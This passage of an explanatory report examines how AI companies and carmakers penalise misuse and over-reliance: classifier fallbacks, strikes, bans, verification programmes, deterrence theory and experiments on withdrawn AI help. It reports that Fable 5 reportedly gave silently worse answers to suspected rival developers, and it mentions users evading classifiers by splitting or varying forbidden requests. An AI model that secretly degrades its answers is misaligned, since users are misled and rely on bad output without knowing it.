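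Switching a conversation to a weaker model is less severe for users than restricting their whole account. A biologist who triggers a switch in one conversation can open another and start on Fable 5 again. Someone planning a poisoning can do the same, although the classifiers will check the new conversation too. Anthropic accepted the drawbacks of blocking biology requests and sending them to a weaker model because it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic.

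If users turn off a similar feature for Claude Opus 5, a flagged conversation pauses, and they can edit the message and retry or choose a weaker model themselves. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, including biology requests. Someone who sends thousands of variations to find a gap has to pay for each one, while an innocent user pays only for the occasional request blocked by mistake.

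Developers can add the same fallback to their own products. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows how to detect a block and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Without a fallback, an application's customers might just see an error.

According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Fable 5 initially gave worse answers, without telling them, to people Anthropic suspected of building competing AI models. After complaints, ClaudeDevs announced for the company, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that these requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 instead. LeoDex reported that the change would also cause more false positives.

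The advantage of hidden throttling is that a rival who doesn't know about it has no reason to rephrase the request or open another account. But it cannot deter people who are unaware of it, and it can seriously mislead users whom the company wrongly suspects. A researcher who gets a bad answer from a model that seems to be working normally may rely on that answer, and has no reason to appeal.

### Getting full capability back

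Users can sometimes regain AI assistance by proving who they are. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely. Approved users can choose settings under which the model refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI also checks whether individuals have set up extra account security and hardware keys, small physical devices used to log in. These make it harder for someone else to take over an account with unusually broad permissions. Approval covers only a particular person or organisation, product and model. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. Approved users must still follow the usage policies.

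In biology, OpenAI has invited applications from eligible researchers at approved organisations, which puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and may adjust its safeguards for people who qualify.

A forgiveness period relies on a clean record, which shows that a user has behaved well recently or at least avoided detection, while an identity check shows that the user is a real person with a plausible reason for the work. The check also makes later penalties more effective, because a verified user cannot replace a lost account as easily as an anonymous user can. However, it burdens people with legitimate work who have no institution behind them or do not want to hand over an identity document.

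### Ending an abusive conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat applications. It did so mainly to explore ways of protecting the models' possible welfare, though it said it remained highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end simulated conversations in which users persisted with harmful requests.

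Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Doing so could leave a person in crisis without help.

When Claude ends a chat, the penalty for the user is very light. They can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there. The only change is that Claude no longer has to answer the latest message. Under OpenAI's more recent plan for people who fixate on violence, several ended chats can lead to a temporary suspension.

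Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying this covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing do not count.

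EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that ending the conversation remains the primary response to abuse in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) notes that the rule against such abuse does not explicitly mention bans. But the rule is part of Anthropic's general usage policy, and the company may suspend or terminate users' access for violating any part of that policy. A ban is therefore possible, though it seems unlikely for a first offence.

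### What companies do about over-reliance

AI companies do much less about over-reliance than about misuse, and most of what they do about over-reliance concerns children. Since August 2025, OpenAI has reminded people to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. Engadget reports that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT now get more frequent reminders. Parents can also block ChatGPT during certain hours and switch on Study Mode, in which the chatbot gives hints before answers.

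Study Mode comes closest to the lockouts in cars, because it withholds some help so that the user has to do more of the work. But a parent decides when to use it, and it works the same way for a teenager who has been thinking hard as for one who has been copying answers.

Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and companions, went further in November 2025 and withdrew open-ended chat from everyone under 18, after first limiting them to two hours a day. This restriction too depended on users' age rather than on how they had used the service.

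Governments have mostly asked companies to give users reminders. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are talking to an AI. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. It also proposed that providers assess how dependent their users had become and intervene in cases of addiction, but did not specify how to intervene.

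OpenAI does not list relying too heavily on a chatbot among its reasons for warning adults or deactivating their accounts. It can warn users for "excessive or abnormal usage patterns", but only if these raise concerns about compliance, which suggests the rule is aimed at automated traffic or shared accounts more than at someone who asks ChatGPT about every decision. Anthropic's policy does not prohibit heavy personal reliance either.

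Over-reliance is easier for a carmaker to judge than for a chatbot company. A driver using a Level 2 system should be watching the road, and a camera can check whether the driver's eyes are on it. A chatbot company would have to decide how much reliance is too much for a particular person, and hours of use are a poor measure. A programmer may use Claude for ten hours a day and test everything it writes, while someone else may ask a single question about a medicine and act on a wrong answer.

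Anthropic sets rules on supervision where mistakes could cause serious harm. Its new policy requires a qualified person to review advice on matters such as medical treatment. It also covers cases where Claude controls vehicles, industrial equipment, medical devices or other machinery without human approval of each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and shut it down whenever necessary, and if the connection to Anthropic fails, the equipment must either halt or stay in a safe condition. A business that left such equipment without this supervision would be over-relying on Claude and could lose access as a result. This duty is weaker than that of a driver using Level 2 automation, who must watch the road constantly, because the qualified person only has to be able to watch. It is also harder to enforce, since Anthropic has no cameras where the equipment operates.

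## What theory predicts about deterrence, errors and hidden misuse

The usual argument for strikes and bans is that people who might lose a useful tool will be more careful with it. Economists and criminologists have studied such threats for decades, mostly fines, prison and the loss of driving licences. Their work predicts when lockouts and bans should reduce misuse and how they could make matters worse.

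### The expected penalty

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) describes the standard economic model, in which a person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty multiplied by the loss it would bring. A 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both have an expected cost of $1,000, so they should deter equally well, at least if people are indifferent to risk itself.

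At $100 a month, a week without Full Self-Driving costs a Tesla subscriber about $23. Suppose that one phone check in 50 leads to a strikeout (an invented figure). For a driver with four strikeouts on record, each check carries an expected cost of about 46 cents, plus a small chance of having to steer by hand for the rest of the trip. The risk of a crash is far more serious, and it hasn't stopped the driver from looking at the phone. Drivers may not be doing this arithmetic, or may not believe that they will crash.

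Polinsky and Shavell note that because perceptions matter, an enforcer may keep the odds of detection secret, hoping that people will overestimate them. If people take a year to notice that detection has improved, the improvement may deter few of them until then.

Taken literally, the basic model implies that penalties should be rare but very severe, because catching people costs money and raising a fine does not. An AI company would be applying the model this way if it monitored few accounts and banned people for life.

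### Certainty and severity

Evidence from criminal justice suggests the opposite. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, a review for economists, found consistent evidence that police presence deters crime, but at most a modest effect from lengthening already long prison sentences. In a later essay, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the conclusion to the chance of being caught. Punishment also depends on later steps such as prosecution and conviction, but nearly all the evidence concerns arrest. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which is hard to measure.

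On this evidence, lockouts in cars should deter better than their mildness suggests, because the camera checks constantly and the penalty follows within moments. A ban from a chatbot is much more severe, but users have little idea how likely it is, and it may come long after the offence. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose visible presence stops people from offending. An attention reminder may work in a similar way, since it shows drivers that the car has detected their inattention before they are locked out.

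Arrest deters people partly because their friends, family and employers may find out, whereas a lockout can remain private. The loss of assistance therefore has to provide more of the deterrence, although it may not have to be large. Nagin describes a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail persuaded people to pay overdue court fines.

Deterrence can also fade. *Progressive penalties*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, cites a meta-analysis of 24 measurements of demerit point systems, which suspend a driver's licence after too many offences. Crashes, deaths and serious injuries fell by 15% to 20%, but the effect disappeared in less than 18 months on average. SWOV says this is probably because the authorities could not keep up the necessary enforcement. If that is right, the effect of strikes in cars should last longer, because a camera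 can keep monitoring drivers just as closely over time.

### The case for graduated penalties

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, studied communities that had managed shared fisheries and irrigation systems for long periods. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists graduated penalties, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, among the features these communities shared. Tesla's strikeouts depend on neither, since a lockout on an empty road counts as much as one in heavy traffic. The communities' monitors were users or partly accountable to users, and most users could help change the rules. Drivers and chatbot users lack both of these features, and it is hard to tell how much graduated penalties would achieve without them.

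*The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992), a chapter on regulating businesses, recommends starting with persuasion. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up a pyramid of penalties, from a warning letter through fines and prosecution to revoking the firm's licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator forgives it. A regulator that can only revoke licences will rarely dare to do so, and firms know this. An AI company whose only penalty was a ban would likewise have to overlook minor violations or ban users for them.

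Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that a mostly punitive approach alienates people who would have complied willingly, and encourages firms to share ways of resisting. But their argument draws on fieldwork in places such as nursing homes, where inspectors talked to managers in person. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite considers flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid itself. Automated strikes copy the pyramid's escalation without the conversation. Google comes closer to the original idea when it emails developers to ask what a project is for. Persuasion also works badly when the two sides will never deal with each other again, which is roughly the situation with someone using a throwaway account.

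Polinsky and Shavell give further reasons to punish repeat offenders more heavily. The threat of a higher penalty next time helps to deter the current offence, and a record of offences helps to identify people who are likely to offend again. Dana (2001) objects in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* that enforcers may be more likely to catch repeat offenders, in which case the best penalty could even decline. Anthropic's more sensitive filters for repeat violators could make detection more likely in this way. If they raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty would triple even if the penalty itself stayed the same.

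Theory does not specify how many strikes to allow. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days, while Facebook restricts particular features for strikes two to six and then blocks people from posting for increasingly long periods. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes both schemes, found no earlier research on how an automated system should choose among several penalties under constraints.

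### What a known limit gives away

Publishing a limit lets users work out how many strikes they can still afford.

Quebec's demerit points offer a close comparison, because they expire after two years. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011) predict that a rational driver will take more care after each new offence, as suspension gets closer, and less care as old offences approach expiry.

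They tested this on about 40,000 licence holders. Among drivers with up to seven points, those with more points were more likely to offend again, because bad drivers collect more points. Above seven points, the pattern reversed. When a driver with seven points committed another two-point offence, the risk of a further violation fell by 19%. This is good evidence that a strike system can deter people near the limit, though only 1.4% of drivers had that many points. Quebec's public insurer also sent a warning letter to drivers who passed seven points, which may explain some of the change.

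The evidence for fewer accidents was weaker. Pinquet and colleagues suggest that drivers close to suspension may have paid more attention to radars without otherwise driving more safely.

The researchers also found an example of weak incentives between steps. From December 1992, Quebec charged drivers an insurance premium that rose in steps with their points. Just before renewal, one more offence would cost a driver with two points about $48 on average, because it would almost certainly lead to the next step, but would cost a driver with four points only about $3. In theory, this gave the driver with the worse record much less reason to be careful, but the researchers found no significant sign that drivers responded to these differences, perhaps because few understood them. A limit is easier to exploit when the car displays the number of strikes remaining, as Tesla's does.

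People also differ in how much they care about penalties. In the New Zealand survey *Self-reported response to a licensing point system* (2018), most drivers said they tried to avoid points altogether. A smaller group said they drove more carefully once they had a few points, and a small minority said points did not influence them. If chatbot users and Tesla drivers respond similarly, strikes mainly change the behaviour of people who become more careful after receiving a few. Suspending those who ignore strikes helps mainly by keeping them off the system for a while.

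### When misuse moves elsewhere

A penalty can reduce misuse where the provider is watching and increase it elsewhere. In an invented example, drivers check their phones 100 times while using driver assistance, and a strike system cuts this to 40. Of the other 60 checks, 30 no longer happen and 30 move to manual driving, because some drivers switch the assistance off before picking up the phone. If a check is three times as dangerous in manual driving, those 30 do as much harm as 90 checks under assistance. The total number of checks falls from 100 to 70, but total harm rises to the equivalent of 130 checks under assistance.

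More generally, suppose that *D* acts of misuse disappear from the monitored system, a share *s* of them move elsewhere, and each one that moves is *r* times as harmful as before. The change in harm is:

*D* × (*s* × *r* − 1)

Withdrawal helps only if *s* × *r* is below one, where *s* is the share of lost checks that move to manual driving and *r* is the risk ratio. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so withdrawal does not help. With a risk ratio of 3, strikes would reduce harm only if fewer than a third of the lost checks moved to manual driving.

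The number of acts deterred affects the size of the change in harm but not its direction. If *s* × *r* is above one, a stronger deterrent does more damage. If a penalty eliminated all 100 checks under assistance and half of them moved to manual driving, harm would rise to 150.

The formula leaves out any safety benefit that attentive drivers lose in a lockout, though the IIHS has seen no evidence of one.

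Displacement may be less of a problem for chatbots. If the best model banned users can find elsewhere is half as useful for the harm they intend, *r* is 0.5, and a ban reduces harm even if all of them move. But *r* could be above one if the service they move to refuses fewer requests, or if nobody there would notice someone planning an attack.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied Italy's points licence, which came with a steep rise in fines for not wearing a seat belt. They concluded that drivers complied selectively, wearing seat belts but speeding and driving drunk more often, and that more people outside the cars died as a result. Research on policing is more encouraging. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations of extra policing in high-crime places, seven of which found significantly less crime. The review found no evidence that much crime had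 moved to the surrounding area, and some of the studies found less crime there too.

The difference may arise because drivers can escape enforcement more easily than drug dealers can. A dealer who moves has to find new customers and may not know where the patrols end, while a driver can switch off assistance in a second and knows that this stops the strikes.

### When misuse hides

Misuse can also stay where it is and become harder to detect. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that a heavier penalty leads fewer people to break a rule but gives those who still break it more reason to conceal what they do.

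Hidden misuse can make a penalty look much more successful than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers commit 100 acts of misuse and the carmaker detects half of them. After it doubles the penalty, misuse falls to 80 acts, but drivers hide it better and the carmaker detects only a quarter. Recorded strikes fall by 60%, from 50 to 20, while actual misuse falls by 20%.

People can also switch to misuse that is harder to detect. In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Raskolnikov argues that when different forms of tax evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the one the government is least likely to detect. A chatbot user might similarly split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking questions.

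Deterrence also depends on how penalties increase with the severity of the offence. In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), raising the fine by the same amount for every offence makes offenders work harder to avoid detection, which may make a worse offence profitable. Raising it faster for worse offences has the intended deterrent effect. If an AI company bans people for minor and serious violations alike, someone who has already risked a ban for a minor violation has little reason not to commit a serious one.

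An obvious response is to penalise concealment, as Tesla does when it permanently disables the system for drivers who use a device to defeat its checks. Sanchirico thinks such penalties work poorly, because they also give people who still cheat a reason to hide it more carefully. It is often better to make concealment difficult, as the UN does with its rule that a driver must not be able to satisfy the system just by tapping the wheel.

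Providers can also reward people for reporting their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection. Offenders face an expected fine of $100, so they would rather confess if doing so reduced the fine to $95, and the rule would deter almost as well as before. OpenAI offers developers a somewhat similar bargain with its safety identifiers, which help it tell a developer's end users apart. If a developer uses them, OpenAI may block one end user instead of the whole organisation.

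### False positives and repeated flags

Strikes are also supposed to protect innocent people, since a detector that wrongly flags someone once is unlikely to do so three times. How well this works depends on the kind of mistakes the detector makes.

A hypothetical service has a million users, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) misuse it. At each check, its detector flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else. The table shows which users the company would punish under different rules.

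| Rule | Misusers punished | Innocent users punished |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 4,500 | 9,950 |
| Three flags in a row, if errors are random | 3,645 | About 1 |
| Three flags in a row, if errors recur for the same people | 3,645 | About 2,490 |

If the company punished people after one flag, more than two-thirds of those punished would be innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent users. Waiting for three independent flags would almost eliminate wrongful punishment. But 855 more misusers would escape, and those caught would already have misused the service three times. That may be acceptable for phone checks but not for attempts to make a biological weapon.

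The last row assumes that the same 9,950 errors all fall on 2% of innocent users, or 19,900 people, each of whom the detector flags half the time. This could happen if a camera misread some drivers' eyes, or a filter classified a security researcher's ordinary work as an attack. One in eight of these 19,900 people would get three flags in a row, and about two-fifths of all the people punished would be innocent. Requiring several strikes filters out random errors but not errors that recur for the same person. A second check helps most if it works differently from the first. For example, a human reviewer can ask what the user does for a living.

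Without a forgiveness period, even random errors add up. If the company checked every user 100 times and punished anyone with three flags in total, about 79,000 innocent users would reach the limit.

False positives also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence depends on how much breaking a rule raises the penalty a person can expect. In the example, misuse raises the chance of a flag from 1% to 90% for most users, but only from 50% to 90% for the unlucky 2%, so the same penalty gives the unlucky users less than half as much reason to behave. They might also take excessive precautions or stop using the service. A nurse who has received two undeserved warnings might stop asking about overdoses.

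### What providers gain and lose

Most of this theory assumes that the enforcer wants what is best for society. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledged in 1998 that economists had done little work on enforcers who pursue their own interests. Carmakers and AI companies enforce rules against their own customers, so their interests matter a great deal.

A company that bans a user loses that person's future payments. If it keeps the user, it may have to pay for some of the harm they do. Suppose a flagged account would bring in another $480, and its owner has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, which a ban would prevent. The expected harm is $1,000. A company liable for all of it would ban the user, but one liable for a tenth would keep the account.

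Neither company considers the user's loss from a ban. If losing access would cost the user $2,000, the fully liable company imposes a ban that does more harm than good. If it would cost only $100, a ban is worthwhile, but the company with little liability won't impose one. Companies therefore tend to be too lenient when strangers bear the harm and too harsh when the user bears most of the cost of a mistake.

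Some penalties cost a provider less than others. Tesla kept billing at least one suspended driver, so a week's suspension may cost it nothing unless the driver cancels. A company also loses no subscription when it bans someone who uses a free chatbot. Companies may prefer throttling to a ban partly because it reduces the risk and keeps the customer.

Losing sight of a user who leaves is bad for public safety, but it may suit the company. In the phone example, the carmaker's records would show that misuse under assistance fell by 60%, even though total harm rose by 30%. The extra crashes would happen in manual driving and would not count against its system. A company that keeps watching a dangerous user can alert the police, but people may blame it if it sees the warning signs and fails to act.

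### How the predictions would appear in data

Most of these predictions would leave a recognisable pattern, but something else could usually produce a similar one.

| Prediction | Expected pattern | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users near a limit take more care | Each user's misuse falls after a new strike and rises as old strikes approach expiry | Riskier users collect more strikes, which hides the effect |
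| Certainty matters more than severity | Better detection reduces misuse more than longer suspensions do | Better detection also increases the number of recorded strikes |
| Misuse moves | It falls on the monitored system and rises elsewhere | The provider's records cover only its own system |
| Misuse hides | Recorded strikes fall faster than an independent measure of misuse | Without that measure, it looks like deterrence |
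| Errors recur | A small group of users has many flags that reviewers later overturn | Persistent misusers also collect many flags |
| Providers follow their own interests | Penalties become stricter after lawsuits, even if misuse has not changed | The company may have learned of a real danger |

Comparing people's behaviour before and after a penalty is not a reliable way to measure the penalty's effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites a study which found that Wikipedia users became more likely to break the rules after being temporarily blocked. The blocks may have provoked them, or Wikipedia may have blocked people whose behaviour was already getting worse.

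A better method is to compare people just above and just below the cutoff for a penalty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) did this with Facebook comments, which Facebook deleted automatically if their score passed a threshold. First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 further interventions by Facebook over the next seven days. Deletion, which came with a warning, reduced this by 0.12, or about half.

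But it also reduced the number of comments they wrote from about 13 to 8.4. Interventions per comment therefore fell by only about a quarter, and much of the improvement came from people commenting less. The study counted only violations that Facebook caught, so some users may have learned to avoid its filter or taken their abuse to another site.

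## What controlled experiments show

Users who receive penalties differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the penalties' effects. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning consequences at random. Few have tested lockouts or bans directly. Most of the relevant ones either withhold AI help for another reason or threaten social media users with a penalty.

### Drivers on a test track

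*Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving* (Llaneras, Cannon and Green, 2017) is the closest work to a lockout test. It studied 25 licensed drivers in a prototype car that mimicked the basic functions of Level 2 driver assistance. It tested a set of alerts that a carmaker might put into production, with consequences for drivers who ignored them. The researchers also made the car drift out of its lane unexpectedly to see how drivers would react.

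The consequences substantially increased compliance with the alerts but did not keep everyone attentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, cite this study as evidence that some drivers on closed tracks disengage long enough to trigger last-resort measures, such as an emergency slowdown and a lockout.

Llaneras and colleagues built on earlier track experiments for the US road safety regulator. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) tested how to get distracted drivers to look back at the road, and whether the prompts kept working over time. They found that the best ways of handing control back to a driver included a non-visual signal, since a driver who is looking at a phone may not see a message on the dashboard. Llaneras and colleagues ran a new study that included consequences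 because the earlier work had used an incomplete version of the alerts.

Twenty-five drivers are too few for a precise estimate. If, hypothetically, 20 had responded to an alert, the true rate could plausibly be between about 61% and 91%. The setting could also have biased the results in either direction. Drivers may respond more readily when they know researchers are watching, but they may also look away for longer because they feel safe on a closed track.

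More fundamentally, although the study supports the idea that alerts work better when ignoring them has consequences, it doesn't show whether a driver who has been locked out is more attentive on the next trip. Seven years later, Mueller and colleagues still described this as unknown. Their own month-long study of Autopilot drivers observed lockouts but didn't assign them at random.

Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that people can learn, after fairly brief use, how long a car waits before its first reminder. A driver who responds promptly to every alert in a one-hour session may be paying attention or may have learned how long they can look away, which is another reason to be cautious about short experiments.

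### Making people think before they see the answer

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance on chatbots and other AI advisers by withholding the AI's answer until the person has thought about the problem. They call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

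Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice, and the researchers made it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The table combines these three forms of withholding and compares them with immediate advice and with no AI.

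| Result | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Withholding the advice reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. This is a worthwhile improvement, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those who had never seen its mistake.

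Overall accuracy did not improve. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice at once, and about 67% when it came later. This is a rough calculation, and the difference may be due to chance. People seem to have rejected more bad advice, but also a little more good advice. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does: it would be if following a wrong suggestion could kill a patient, but probably not if the AI were choosing a recipe.

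The 30-second wait could add six and a half minutes to a block of 13 questions. Participants also rated the systems that withheld advice as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They liked and trusted these systems slightly less on average, but neither difference was statistically significant. More clearly, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that judged these designs by customer satisfaction might therefore drop the ones that worked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the same approach to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse and trust the system less.

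The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work went from 2% to 11% at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Everyone else went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did get better at spotting the right ingredient.

These delays applied to everyone, including people who would have checked the AI's advice anyway, whereas a lockout is supposed to be more selective. But the experiment shows that withholding an answer very briefly, for half a minute or until the user clicks to see it, can change how people use it. An AI company worried about over-reliance could try this long before suspending anyone.

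### Advising only some of the time

A more selective approach is to have the AI give advice only when it is likely to improve on the person's own decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that learned to do this. One from 2025 adapted to each person's strengths, so somebody good at one kind of case would get less advice on it. This made the advice more likely to improve on the person's first judgment.

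Wolczynski and colleagues studied how people respond to such a system. They recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed checks that they were paying attention and understood the instructions. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They gave their own answer first and could change it after hearing from the AI.

The AI withheld its advice from one group on two of the first six decisions and displayed "No advice available." The other group always got advice. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups and recommended something other than the person's first choice. The researchers measured how often people switched.

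People who rated their own financial skills highly accepted 53.3% of the AI's advice if it had withheld some earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted 68.1% if the AI had withheld advice and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the two groups. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people get tired of weighing the AI's opinion against their own. When the AI gave advice every time, these people accepted less of it as the session went on, even though it was always sound.

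These results count against the idea that occasionally withdrawing advice makes users more independent. The people most inclined to accept advice hardly changed, and the confident ones became more willing to follow it. That did no harm in this experiment because the AI never gave bad advice, so the results can't show whether withholding advice would reduce over-reliance on an AI that makes mistakes.

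The comparison also has a problem. When participants' first choice was sound, the AI gave the first group no advice but advised the second group to switch to an equally good option. Part of the difference may come from this rather pointless advice annoying confident participants in the second group, rather than from the AI's silence making the first group more receptive.

The explanation people received probably matters too. The researchers told them that the AI would give advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, but the researchers actually chose the two decisions at random, so nobody lost advice because of anything they had done. A user who takes "No advice available" to mean that the AI has nothing useful to add may respond quite differently from one who is told "You have relied on this assistant too much".

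### Losing AI help after using it

In several experiments, people used AI for a while and then lost access to it. These experiments are often cited as evidence of dependence, but they also give some idea of how well a locked-out user would manage without AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in the autumn of 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The experiment had four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

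KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with a version that gave hints, similar to ChatGPT's Study Mode, solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. In this trial, the effect of losing AI depended on the kind of help students had been getting.

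*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

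| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone could do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In all, the exclusions removed about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which probably left more weak students in the AI group.

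The second version fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the other group a sidebar that disappeared, in case the sudden change on the screen was distracting. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, which also used a pretest, the gap was 0.42 standard deviations, and people who had lost the AI did skip significantly more. These results are good evidence that people solve fewer problems just after losing AI than they would if they had never had it, and weaker evidence that they also give up more easily.

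In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task. If the pattern is real, a lockout would affect over-reliant users most, because they would be the least prepared to work alone.

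Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Solving a problem alone feels slow after watching an AI finish one in seconds, and people who have let the AI do the work haven't found out what they can do without it. Either could make someone who has lost access to a chatbot look for another one instead of trying harder.

These experiments don't measure the effect of removing AI as a penalty. They compared people who had used AI with people who had never had it, so part of the gap may be due to practice that the AI users missed. To measure the effect of a lockout, researchers would have to give everybody the AI, take it away from a random half of those who over-relied on it, and then give it back. If the lockout worked, that half would then use the AI more carefully than the other half. Liu and colleagues couldn't test this because they never gave participants the AI back.

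The tests also came immediately after removal and included only three problems. A student who struggles with the first three might recover by the thirtieth, which would make a week's suspension less harmful than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts, but they cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates' performance remained lower after coursework with AI. Test scores also don't measure other harms of withdrawal, such as grief over a lost AI companion.

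### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of strikes, suspensions or throttling on chatbot or API users. Companies change these penalties often but have not reported testing them against one another.

A large AI company could probably find enough users who had broken a minor rule to test whether suspensions reduce misuse. Suppose that 20% of people who get a warning misuse a chatbot again within a month, and that a week's suspension would reduce this to 15%. A trial with about 900 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

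The ethical objection is stronger. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* points out that leaving randomly chosen users unmoderated means leaving up content that may hurt others, and that malicious users might exploit this. An AI company could hardly justify choosing at random which users to ban for trying to poison someone. But it could randomly assign users one of two penalties for a minor offence, or one of two suspension lengths. Tesla could have tried its shorter forgiveness period on half its cars before extending it to all of them, to find out whether drivers became less careful.

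For now, the best substitutes come from social media.

### Warning people that they may be suspended

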